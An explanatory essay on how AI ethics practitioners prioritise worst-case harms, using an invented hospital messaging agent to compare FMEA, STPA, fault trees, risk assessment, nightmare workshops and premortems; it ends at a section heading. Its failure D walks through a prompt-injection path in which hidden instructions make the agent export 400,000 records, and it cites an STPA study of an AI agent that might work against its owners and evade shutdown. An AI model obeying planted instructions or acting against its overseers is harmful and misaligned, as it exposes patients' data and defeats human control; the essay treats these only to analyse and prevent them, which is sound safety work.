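# Worst-case thinking about AI harms and how ethics practitioners choose which failures to put first

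## What counts as a worst case for an AI system

Worst-case thinking about AI means asking how badly a system could hurt people and using the answer to decide which possible failures to examine first. Safety engineers in aerospace and medical devices have worked in a similar way for decades. People who assess AI systems have adopted it partly because they run out of time. A few colleagues can name hundreds of ways for a system to go wrong, and may then have a few weeks to test a dozen of them. But people use "worst case" to mean at least three different things, which can lead assessors to different failures in the same system, so agreeing to start with the worst case doesn't settle the order.

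### Who does the assessing

The assessors are *ethics practitioners*, people whose job is to find and reduce harms from AI systems, either inside a company or as outside advisers and auditors. Few of them have that title. Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, read 79 job postings, interviewed 14 people in such jobs, and sorted the work into seven occupations: two kinds of researcher, data scientist, engineer, manager, director and policy analyst. Large technology companies can afford such staff, while smaller firms mostly rely on published guidance or hire a consultant. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies. Only two were engineers. The rest did research, managed, or reviewed other people's projects, which suggests that most of them depend on someone else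 to fix the problems they find.

Responsible AI work has shifted since about 2023 from improvised efforts by individual advocates to named roles and routine procedures, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies. Yet more than 120 of those studies report that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Product teams often set practitioners' timetables, and some practitioners told researchers that they only had time for surface-level bias checks.

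Much of this work takes the form of an *audit*, a structured examination of a system against stated standards, which may be ethical, legal or the organisation's own. Either the maker's staff or outsiders can carry one out, and how much it covers depends on their time and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system, querying several versions of the model and seeing a limited amount of non-public information. At the highest, they verify continuously, using methods designed to detect deception by the company. Choosing what to examine first matters much more when auditors have only a few weeks than when they have permanent access.

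### Harm, hazard and failure

Rismani, Shelby and their co-authors remark that the literature has no agreed definitions of harm, failure and risk, and no agreed account of how they relate. A workable approach is to define harm as AI ethics research does and the other terms as safety engineering does.

A *harm* is a setback, caused by the design, deployment or use of an AI system, to the interests of a person or group. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of this kind, taken from Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark. Under this definition, a system can cause harm even when it does exactly what its designers meant it to do.

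A *hazard* is a state of the system or its surroundings from which harm can follow. An unlocked medicine cabinet is a hazard even on a day when nobody takes anything from it. A *failure mode* is a specific way in which a part, function or step can go wrong, such as a lock that jams open. *Severity* is how bad a harm is if it happens, and *likelihood* is how probable it is over a stated period or number of uses. People tend to leave off the period, and then the number means very little. A fault with a likelihood of one in a thousand per message happens about once every two years in a system that handles ten messages a week, but about twice a day in one that handles 2,000 a day.

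### An invented hospital agent

A made-up system makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that a hospital uses an AI agent, meaning a program that takes actions as well as writing text. Patients write to it through the hospital's app. It answers the routine messages, looks things up in the patients' records when it needs to, and flags the urgent messages for a nurse. It handles 2,000 messages a day and has been in use for some months. Neither the hospital nor the agent exists, and every figure attached to them is an invention too. The team that assesses this *hospital agent* has written down five failures:

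- **(A)** It misses an emergency. A patient describes a heart attack in vague words, and the agent files the message as routine.
- **(B)** It serves patients who write in a second language worse. Its answers to them are more often wrong or incomplete.
- **(C)** It shows one patient's record to another.
- **(D)** A manipulated message makes it export the whole database. An outsider hides instructions in the text, and the agent carries them out.
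- **(E)** Staff gradually stop reading messages themselves, because the agent is usually right.

These are different kinds of worst case. A and C are failure modes with an obvious victim, and D is a failure mode that needs an attacker. B is a harm to a group that can occur even when every component works to specification. E is a hazard. Nobody is harmed on the day a nurse stops double-checking, but from then on no one will catch a missed emergency.

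### Three meanings of "worst case"

Engineers who plan for disasters don't share one definition of "worst-case" either. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review of Britain's national risk assessment, notes that each user or organisation defines the term for itself. Most uses of the term that matter for AI fall under three headings.

The *worst conceivable outcome* is the worst thing anyone can imagine, whether or not they can explain how it would happen. For the hospital agent, it might be a night on which the agent tells every patient to stop taking their medicine, all of them obey, and thousands die. Imagining such outcomes has some use as a warm-up, and the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a study of slow-moving national risks, recommends that workshops begin with an exercise in which the group rejects nothing as too improbable. But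 the worst conceivable outcome is close to useless as a guide to testing. With enough imagination, people can think of a way for almost any system with a network connection to cause mass death, so the worst conceivable outcome is the same for the hospital agent as for an agent that books hotel rooms.

The *plausible worst case* is the worst outcome for which someone can describe a causal path that known facts do not rule out. The medicine story fails this test, because the agent can only reply to people who have written to it. Failure D passes:

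1. An attacker registers as a patient and buries instructions in a long list of symptoms.
2. The agent treats the instructions as if they came from the hospital.
3. It has permission to read every record, since any patient might write in, and it has an export tool, since the hospital uses it to send files to other clinics.
4. It sends all 400,000 records to an address that the attacker controls.

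The team judges this worse than any death it can trace a path to, because it affects so many people and nobody can take the records back. Another team might well disagree. The exercise is useful because the hospital can check each step. If it finds that the export tool handles only one record at a time, the path fails and the plausible worst case shrinks. Likelihood plays almost no part, so a path with a one-in-a-million chance qualifies as well as one with a one-in-ten chance.

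The *reasonable worst case* takes likelihood into account. The term comes from government emergency planning, particularly the National Risk Register, the UK government's public list of the most serious risks to the country. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the "worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". A planner starts from something like the plausible worst case and excludes the least likely outcomes, so that preparation is in proportion to the danger.

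The British method attaches a scenario to each risk, so a team that applies it to the hospital agent gets five reasonable worst cases rather than one. In D, the whole database would get out only if the network's block on very large transfers were down during the attack. The team puts the chance of a successful manipulation within five years at 1 in 50 and the chance that the block is down at 1 in 100. If the two are independent, the combined chance is 1 in 5,000. The team has decided to ignore anything below 1 in 1,000, so it plans for the theft of 300 records instead. The most severe scenario left on its list is then A's, in which a patient with a heart attack waits overnight for a reply and dies. The worst case for this single system is therefore thousands of deaths from false advice, the loss of 400,000 records, or one death from a missed message, depending on which definition the team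 uses.

The last of those answers also depends on where the team sets its cut-off. British planners once put a number on "highly unlikely", and it was much lower than everyday speech would suggest. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024), the national assessments of 2014 and 2016 left out any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. By that standard, the hospital's 1-in-5,000 scenario stays on the list, and the reasonable worst case for D becomes the whole database. A team that uses the term without giving its cut-off has told readers little. The team also has to estimate a scenario's likelihood before it can exclude it, and for an attack that nobody has tried, that estimate may be little better than a guess.

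The British approach has a more serious problem, which the Inquiry traced through the planning for Covid-19. Before the pandemic, planners worked with only two reasonable worst cases for human infectious disease. The 2019 version of the influenza scenario had 820,000 deaths. The scenario for any other new infection, which planners modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, had 200. No scenario covered a new pathogen other than influenza that spread at pandemic scale, and the Inquiry called that gap a fundamental error. The two figures were also not comparable, because planners left the effect of countermeasures out of the influenza scenario but assumed in the other that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control.

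The hospital team could make the same mistake. Failure A causes a late reply if a nurse still reads every message within the hour, but a death if staff have stopped reading them. A scenario for failure A could describe either outcome unless it states which safeguards are working.

The Inquiry recommended a wider range of scenarios for each risk. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, had told it that multiple pandemic scenarios would have taken more resources than her office had. Ethics practitioners say much the same about their own work. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 register, offers a compromise in which a risk gets an additional scenario if the impacts would be substantially different or would call for significantly different planning. That seems about right for a small team too. The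 hospital needs two scenarios for A, one with attentive staff and one without, and can probably manage with one for C.

### Rare, extreme and sudden

Even a team that has settled on a definition can look for the wrong failures, because "worst case" suggests a rare, sudden event. The definition of severity doesn't require a harm to be rare or sudden.

Severe harms are not always rare. The 2026 register gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen its highest impact score and puts the likelihood at 5–25%, the second-highest of its five bands. Many rare failures also hardly matter. If the hospital agent garbles appointment times only on 29 February, a few people make a wasted trip.

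Ordinary inputs can also lead to severe harms. *If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended*, a training card for project teams at the UK Ministry of Defence, describes worst-case testing as stress-testing under extreme, high-risk or failure-prone conditions, and its examples include adversarial attacks, poisoned data and runaway systems. The card also states that a strategic decision based on a wrong recommendation from a trusted system could have a far greater ethical impact than any single action by a lethal autonomous weapon. This fits badly with the card's own definition, because the input in such a case doesn't have to be unusual. In failure A, too, the fatal message may read "felt a bit off since lunch, should I come in?" A team that tests its agent only with bizarre text has a fair chance of finding failure D but may never find A.

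Suddenness is perhaps the hardest of these associations to set aside. British planners distinguish acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from chronic ones, which erode the economy, security or way of life over years. Their 2026 guide gives the evolving impact of AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 such risks and uses a separate method for them, on the grounds that conventional scoring by probability and impact works less well for systemic, continuous problems. E is chronic in this sense. It did not happen on a particular day, so a log of incidents would have no entry for it.

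B is also chronic, and it could be the worst of the five. Suppose that 200 of the day's 2,000 messages come from patients writing in a second language, and that the agent's error rate for them is two percentage points higher than for everyone else. That makes four extra bad answers a day, or 1,460 a year. Most of them lead to a second message or a missed appointment. If one in a hundred delays treatment that the patient urgently needed, about 15 people a year come to serious harm, whereas the reasonable worst case for A was a single death. Some writers argue that slow harms like these can build up into a catastrophe, but the hospital's comparison holds without that claim. It does require someone to have counted the errors separately for each language, which a team focused on what could go wrong in one night has no particular reason to do.

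## Tracing failures through a system's parts and controls

The hospital team listed its five failures from memory and imagination, and the list doesn't show what the team forgot. Safety engineers deal with this problem by working through a description of the system in a fixed order, so that what they examine depends less on who takes part. They go through the system part by part in *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), and through the ways people and machines control one another in *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA). The two procedures can reveal different failures in the same system, as the hospital agent illustrates.

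### FMEA: part by part

Engineers have used FMEA on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power plants. They can apply it to a whole bicycle, to its tyre, or to the process of putting the bicycle together. Rismani and colleagues set it out in seven steps:

1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of the process.
2. For each one, list the failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure mode and rate its severity from 1 to 10.
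4. Identify the cause and rate how likely it is to occur.
5. Note the controls that might catch the failure, and rate detection too.
6. Multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number.
7. Recommend an action for each failure mode, starting with the highest numbers.

The result is a large table with one row for each failure mode. For failure A, in which the agent misses an emergency, the hospital team's row might look like this, turned on its side and without the ratings:

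| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Sort each incoming message as urgent or routine |
| Failure mode | Files an urgent message as routine |
| Effect | A patient with a heart attack waits overnight for a reply and may die |
| Cause | The patient describes the symptoms vaguely |
| Detection | A nurse reads every message within the hour |
| Recommended action | Have nurses write 200 vaguely worded emergencies, and test the agent on them before every update |

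This work has turned the team's general worry about missed emergencies into a test that somebody could run next week. The same approach suits failure C, where the function is looking up a record and the failure mode is opening the wrong one.

The team's detection entry for failure A lists the nurse as a safeguard, but in failure E busy nurses gradually stop checking the agent's work because it is nearly always right. The row for A therefore makes the missed emergency look less dangerous than it is. The table has no row for E because it covers only the agent's functions, and the agent still sorts messages as well as it ever did.

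A careful team could still find E with FMEA. If it listed "nurse reads the message" as a step in the process, it would have to ask how that step could go wrong, and the obvious answer is that the nurse doesn't read it. But people asked to assess an AI product tend to list the product's parts, which don't include the nurse.

### STPA: control by control

STPA is a four-step method that grew out of work by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. In the early 2000s, she proposed that engineers should treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. She argued that accidents often come from interactions between components that are all working. Engineers have since used STPA in aviation, nuclear power and space programmes.

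The team names the *losses*, STPA's term for outcomes that the system's stakeholders can't accept, and then the hazards that lead to them. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in its surroundings, so identifying hazards takes some worst-case thinking. For the hospital, one loss is the death of a patient. A matching hazard is that a message describing an emergency sits in the routine queue and no human has read it. In the worst conditions, the patient is alone, waits for a reply instead of calling an ambulance, and dies. The team then rewrites the hazard as a constraint that the system must meet, which is that a human reads every emergency message within an hour.

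The team draws a *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. At the hospital, the head nurse sets the duty nurses' workload, the duty nurses check and correct the agent's sorting, and the agent replies to patients. For feedback, patients write again if they are unhappy, the agent shows its labels to the duty nurses, and the head nurse sees how long the queue is. Each controller also has a *process model*, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls. A duty nurse's process model includes a rough idea of how often the agent makes mistakes.

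**Unsafe control actions.** The team takes every control action on the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe in four ways. For "duty nurse checks the agent's sorting", the answers might be:

- *Not done:* the nurse skips a message that the agent has misfiled.
- *Done, with a bad result:* the nurse moves a real emergency out of the urgent queue.
- *Done at the wrong time:* the nurse reads the message the next morning.
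- *Done for the wrong length of time:* the nurse checks everything for the first few months, then stops while the agent is still misfiling some emergencies.

The last of these is failure E. The team could find it by asking what would happen if the checking stopped too soon, as they would ask about any other continuous control, even if nobody had worried about complacency beforehand.

Finally, the team works out **loss scenarios**, which explain why each unsafe action would happen. The nurse's process model may be wrong because the agent was right in every case the nurse has seen lately. Feedback may be missing because a patient whose emergency the agent overlooked goes to another hospital by ambulance, and nobody connects the two events. The head nurse may notice the short queues and give the duty nurses other work. Each scenario suggests a remedy. For instance, the hospital could slip a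 few invented emergencies into the routine queue every week and tell the nurses how many they and the agent caught.

STPA has no counterpart to FMEA's ratings. Analysts don't estimate likelihood, so a team deciding what to test first has a long, unranked list. The team can still trace each item back to a loss and start with the losses it considers worst.

### STPA on real and imagined AI systems

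Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, found a failure much like failure E. They applied STPA to three AI systems: a Dutch hospital's model for predicting sepsis in premature babies, an insulin controller under development in Canada, and the text-to-image tools that some artists use for storyboards. They identified twelve unsafe control actions in the clinical use of the sepsis model. For example, a physician might delay a blood test because no alarm had sounded, or the system might raise so many alarms that clinicians learned to ignore them. They point out that even if an audit of the model alone found its accuracy and fairness acceptable, a baby could still die because a clinician trusted the alert too much or misread it.

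The model was running in the background at the time, and clinicians weren't using it for diagnosis, so the analysts were describing a possible path to harm rather than one they had observed. Their diagrams are still relevant to the hospital agent. Physicians sit at the top of the control structure if they may ignore the alert, but the alert sits above them if the hospital requires them to follow it. In failure E, the agent moves up the control structure in the same way, without anyone having decided that it should.

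This work led to PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for using STPA on AI. Rismani and colleagues found that the four steps worked for AI with some adjustments. They widened the losses beyond death and damage to include harms such as lost privacy, and drew the system's boundaries around the work of building and using a model, since developers have little direct control over what a model learns. They also added a type of loss scenario they consider specific to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what the system can do faster than the safeguards change. This would happen at the hospital if an update from its supplier led the agent to advise on doses while the nurses' checking rules still covered only appointments and symptoms.

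Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a harder case, a system that might work against its owners. In this imagined case, an AI company uses a language-model agent for internal research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case, a structured argument that this arrangement was safe enough. Mylius found further causes of failure that the safety case would need to address. Some were technical, such as a bug in a reset function, and others were organisational, such as security staff who lack the authority to insist on a shutdown.

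This comparison supports using a systematic method over using none, but it gives little reason to choose STPA over FMEA. The original sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so adding to it was fairly easy, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have led to the same causes.

The obvious objection is how much work the analysis takes. Mylius answers it with a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a system. If they had done the analysis earlier, the company could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the pilot studied service reliability, and five months is too long for an auditor who has only a few weeks. A more helpful suggestion is to pick one loss and, at the third step, examine only the unsafe control actions that could lead to it. The team still has to draw the full diagram, but it can skip most of the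 later work.

### Fault trees and event trees

People who model the risks of advanced AI usually want probabilities as well as a list of possible failures, so they need to know how events combine. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews the standard diagrams for showing this and suggests how to use them for AI.

A *fault tree* starts from the unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, which the analyst joins with AND or OR. Suppose the unwanted event is that nobody reacts in time to a message about a heart attack. For this to happen, the agent must file the message as routine AND the nurses must fail to catch it. The nurses fail to catch it if they have stopped reading routine messages, OR read this one too late, OR misjudge it. The smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the unwanted event are called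 *minimal cut sets*. Analysts often look at these first because they are the most direct routes to failure. This tree has three, each pairing the agent's mistake with one of the nurses' lapses.

An *event tree* runs forwards from a starting event and splits at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. For failure D, the tree starts when an attacker manipulates the agent and splits at the network's block on large transfers. The attacker steals 300 records if the block works and the whole database if it fails. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model able to write very convincing phishing messages. The tree splits on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attackers reach critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. Modellers often use an event tree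 for the sequence and a fault tree for each safeguard in it. A *bow-tie* diagram joins the two trees at a single critical event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right.

Suppose the agent misfiles one emergency in 200, and a nurse who reads everything overlooks one in 50 of those. If the two failures are independent, one emergency in 10,000 gets past both. If the nurses have stopped reading, one in 200 does, which is 50 times as many. Now suppose the supplier improves the agent until it misfiles only one in 400, and the nurses stop reading because of the improvement. Then 25 times as many emergencies are missed as with the poorer agent and attentive nurses, and a fault tree with independent branches would not show this increase.

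Touzet and colleagues observe that published efforts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies. Attackers create another kind because they learn from their failures, so an analyst who treats a hundred failed attacks as independent trials will underestimate the chance that the next one succeeds.

A tree can also break a system down only so far. An engineer can divide a power network into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that nobody can do this with a modern neural network, because it doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates and may fail in ways that nobody included in the tree. In the hospital's tree, the branch has to stop at "the agent files the message as routine". The team can measure how often this happens, but can't calculate it from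 the failure rates of smaller parts.

### A trial with 21 students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared how much fault trees, FMEA and STPA find when different teams analyse the same systems. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most with little experience of safety analysis, into three teams of seven. The teams wrote software safety requirements for three systems: a train's door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. Each team used each method once, on a different system every time, with two hours of training before each two-hour session.

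The averages came out in the same order on every measure:

| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant between every pair of methods (p = 0.021 for STPA against FMEA). STPA also took 22 minutes longer than FMEA on average, which was a statistically significant difference. The extra time probably doesn't explain all of STPA's advantage, since the STPA teams spent 23% longer but found a share about 36% larger. They were also close to the two-hour limit and might have found more without it. In the questionnaires, the students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

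In the first column, "all requirements" means everything the students wrote down with any of the methods, since no one had a complete list to check against. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which can only happen if the researchers counted duplicates separately or if no two teams ever found the same requirement, which is hard to believe of three teams studying the same train door. So the column may measure little more than who wrote the longest list. The count of types is less open to this problem, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner based their types partly on Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured her method. Neither column is weighted by severity, so a requirement that prevents a mid-air collision counts for as much as one that prevents a minor fault in a door.

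How far this result applies to AI depends on the part of the system. The students worked from design documents for systems made of sensors, commands and controllers. The hospital's export tool, network block and message queues are similar, so the result is a modest reason to expect STPA to do well on them. But it is a poor guide to whether the agent will recognise "felt a bit off since lunch" as an emergency, because no design document specifies how the agent decides.

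### When nobody can finish the list

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate the chances of rare disasters. The method ordinarily depends on a good understanding of how a system can fail. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt it for AI while accepting that nobody can list all the ways an AI system could cause harm. In their version, assessors sample the possibilities in a structured way. The researchers favour breadth over depth because they think addressing the right question matters more than the quality of the answer.

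The sampling follows a taxonomy with four main categories. *Capabilities* are what the system can do, and *domain knowledge* is the information it has on subjects such as medicine or computer security. *Affordances* are the tools, access and surroundings that let it act. *Impact domains* are the areas where harm occurs, from a person's body to the power grid. Each category branches through five levels to individual hazards. The taxonomy is meant to be complete only in its top three levels. The lower levels contain examples, and assessors have to add hazards that fit their own system.

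In *bottleneck analysis*, assessors take one aspect of the system at a time and imagine it at the highest level it could plausibly reach, with the others held fixed. They then ask which new harms become possible, and at what point. The hospital team might do this with the agent's access to other systems. The agent can currently read and export records. If the hospital later let it renew prescriptions, a manipulated message could change a patient's dose. Failures A to E don't cover that harm, so giving the agent this access should trigger a new assessment.

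*Aspect interaction analysis* looks for harms that arise when aspects of a system combine. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in a message does little damage if it has no access to anything, and neither does an export tool that only trusted staff can operate, but together they produce failure D. Assessors go through the aspects in pairs and ask whether their interaction could open a new path to harm, make an existing harm worse, or change its nature. Because 20 aspects make 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from catalogues of known and imagined threats for groups of three or more, instead of trying them all.

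They also ask assessors to consider harm from both competence and incompetence, because a system can do damage by succeeding at something nobody wanted. Failure A is incompetence. Failure E is harder to classify because the agent does its job well, which leads the nurses to stop reading. A team that looks only for the agent's mistakes could easily miss this failure.

Assessors trace hazards forwards to harms, using tools such as event trees, and trace harms backwards to their causes, as in a fault tree. Expert reviewers particularly liked this two-way tracing and how the framework breaks up complicated scenarios and records uncertainty. They asked for calibration exercises and more detailed advice on modelling threats. Their approval does not show that assessors who use the framework miss fewer hazards, and its authors leave measuring coverage and consistency to future studies.

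### What the procedures leave to imagination

Mylius argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly confident that they have found every significant risk. That seems right, but a systematic method isn't enough on its own. A team that completes an STPA table has asked four questions about every control action on its diagram. For five control actions, that is 20 questions, and anyone can check the table for blank cells. But this check won't reveal a control action that the team left off the diagram, because the table has no cells for it.

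In the PHASE case studies, the analysts left nurses and parents out of their diagram of the sepsis model's clinical use to keep it simple, so none of the twelve unsafe control actions is a nurse's. Where they drew the boundary of the analysis also affected which failures they found. When they analysed the insulin controller in operation, they found 17 unsafe control actions, which all concerned wrong doses and did not directly involve a social or ethical risk. When they analysed the design of the same controller, one of the loss scenarios was that developers might train it without data from under-represented groups, for whom its doses could then be ineffective.

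The hospital team could miss Failure B, the worse service for patients who write in a second language. In an FMEA, they would probably record it only as "gives a wrong answer", with one error rate for all patients. In an STPA that started from deaths and data leaks, they might never separate patients by language. The PHASE guideline makes the failure easier to find because it refers analysts to a published taxonomy of harms that includes quality of service. But the team would then be looking up a kind of harm that the taxonomy's creators had already imagined.

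Rismani and colleagues write that PHASE "cannot compel an analyst to be exhaustive", and its instructions tell analysts to brainstorm both hazards and loss scenarios. They see an advantage in requiring analysts to write down the losses at the start, because other people can then notice what is missing and object. They also suggest having several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, work separately and compare their lists. The Stuttgart results support this advice, because seven-person teams using STPA still missed, on average, three in ten of the types of requirement that the students collectively found.

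The hospital team's diagram also leaves out relatives who send messages. A daughter writing from another city about her father's chest pain can't answer the agent's question about how he looks now. The team can fill in every cell of its table without thinking of her, but a receptionist who has taken similar calls might think of her straight away.

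## Imagining harms with teams, incident records and language models

If a receptionist can think of a harm that is missing from a full table, then asking different people, or asking the question differently, may help more than reviewing the diagram again. A team can also look up what has gone wrong elsewhere or have a language model list hundreds of possible harms. These methods all make the list longer, but it is much less clear that they help anyone find the worst harms.

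### Starting from nightmares

Reid Blackman, a former philosophy professor who advises large companies on AI ethics, used to have his clients start from their values. A board would say it valued fairness but be unable to say what that meant, so his team would turn it into procedures, such as checking for bias at every stage of development. In an interview with the management podcast People Managing People, he says that executives found this boring and that a company-wide policy usually took a year or more to pass. One client was still introducing staff to its policy on generative AI when AI agents arrived and made the policy outdated. He also thinks fixed procedures suit agents badly, because a checklist of twenty might include ten that are irrelevant to a particular agent and omit ten others that it needs.

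His replacement is the *Ethical Nightmare Challenge*, which he sets out in a 2026 book of that name. It consists of three questions:

1. What are the organisation's ethical nightmares with AI?
2. What resources does it have to avoid them?
3. How will it train people to use those resources?

A group can ask these questions about one system, a department or a whole company. For a system bought from a supplier, Blackman wants a team that includes the department that will use it, data scientists, and people from legal, risk and compliance, ideally with someone from the supplier too. He doesn't expect the team to get anywhere without help, so he gives it a worksheet with seven steps. The members list the nightmares, score each one for likelihood and impact, and rank them by an overall "nightmare score", although such a score can put a frequent nuisance above a rare death. They also work out how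 to monitor the system once it is running.

At the hospital, the team might consist of a duty nurse, a receptionist, a lawyer, someone from IT and an engineer from the agent's supplier. That would already be an improvement, because the receptionist knows that relatives write in and the engineer knows what the next update will let the agent do.

Blackman's main argument for beginning with disasters is that people agree about them more easily. Executives give contradictory answers when he asks what fair AI looks like, but they can readily describe an outcome that would horrify them. He accepts that some disagreement remains. He is probably right about failure A, the missed emergency, since nobody at the hospital would dispute that an avoidable death is a nightmare. People are more likely to disagree about failure B, the worse service for patients who write in a second language. The lawyer may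 regard four extra bad answers a day as a normal problem with a new system, while the receptionist considers them a scandal. They would then be disagreeing about what fairness requires, which the method was supposed to avoid.

Blackman asks for ethical, reputational and legal nightmares together, and he mentions angry investors as one sign that an outcome qualifies. But damage to the hospital's reputation is not a harm to a patient. Failure C, in which the agent shows one patient's record to another, would bring in lawyers and reporters, and a nervous management might put it first for that reason. A worksheet column for who gets hurt would at least make the difference visible.

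The argument from plain language seems stronger. Blackman observes that human resources staff may have nothing to say about "data minimisation", but they can tell a data scientist that they dread discovering that an AI tool has systematically kept women over 40 from being interviewed. This matters to ethics practitioners, who mostly rely on other people to fix problems. However, one client, a manager at a financial company, worried that the word "nightmares" would sound too negative to colleagues.

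Finally, a company can start quickly by trying the method with two or three teams in a ten-week pilot, without waiting for board approval. This is an advantage over a policy that takes a year, but a quick start is not evidence of how many serious harms the teams will find.

Blackman sells the method. The website for The Ethical Nightmare Challenge puts a trademark sign after the name and offers courses, including one on leading a team through the seven steps. In the interview, he supports his claims with his experience advising clients but doesn't compare his teams with others that started from values or from an FMEA table. He says he used to dismiss as sales talk the idea that AI ethics makes companies faster, but that AI agents changed his mind.

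### Assuming that the project has failed

Researchers have run experiments on a closely related method, the *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed for project teams. The team assumes that its project has already failed and explains why. *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service training sheet based on Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*, allows about an hour for the exercise. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and sees a complete, embarrassing disaster, but can't see what caused it. Everyone spends three minutes writing down possible reasons, then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until nobody has any left. The team addresses the two or three most worrying items, arranges another meeting for the rest, and reviews the list every few months.

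According to the sheet, people who simply brainstorm about what could go wrong tend to assume the plan will work, which limits what they think of. Having them start by imagining that the plan has failed is meant to remove that assumption.

The premortem and Blackman's exercise fit together well. His first question produces a list of disasters, and a premortem can then take one of them and list its possible causes. The hospital's leader might say, "It is next March. A patient has died after the agent filed a message as routine and no nurse read it. Why?" The receptionist might write that the message came from the patient's daughter. A duty nurse might write that the nurses gave up checking in the autumn, which is failure E. Writing before anyone speaks helps because the head nurse is in the room and nobody wants to be the first to mention that the checks had lapsed.

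Collins writes in *The premortem* that the academic evidence for the technique is thin. When Klein described it in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, he cited only one study, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989). They found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein reported this as a finding that the exercise "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But Mitchell and her co-authors counted the reasons without assessing their quality, so a team could list 30% more causes and still miss the most important one.

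Later experiments mostly measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, in five groups that used different methods. Collins reports that the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students proposed solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a possible security breach. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it had succeeded and those who did an unrelated task.

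Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad. But a drop in confidence would help the hospital little unless it came with a reason the team could test. The rebound in confidence is a bit worrying, because people can feel reassured by a solution that doesn't work.

An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), also described by Collins, is a better test for present purposes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics then scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, without knowing which technique had produced it. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could also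 check the lists against serious problems that the original planners had missed, and the premortem teams had found more of them. Gallop's thesis on the technique, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests.

This is decent evidence that experienced people find more with a premortem than with ordinary brainstorming. It doesn't show how a premortem compares with FMEA or STPA, the hospital's other options, and the panel did not score severity.

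Engineers who use premortems at work seem to like them. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at Savannah River, a nuclear site, and said they had greatly enhanced teams' ability to identify risks. This is an industry's judgement of its own practice, without random assignment, but the fact that teams kept holding premortems for that long suggests they found them useful.

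It is less certain that teams act on the failures they list. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) studied ten teams with 68 members that ran premortems early in a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their games.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) summarises four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but participants also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about personal tasks, so the finding may not carry over to a safety review. Staff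 at the hospital would certainly be tempted to blame outside causes, since "the patient was vague" and "the supplier sent us a faulty update" are both plausible and convenient. For each reason, the leader could ask what the hospital would have had to do differently.

### Looking up what has already happened

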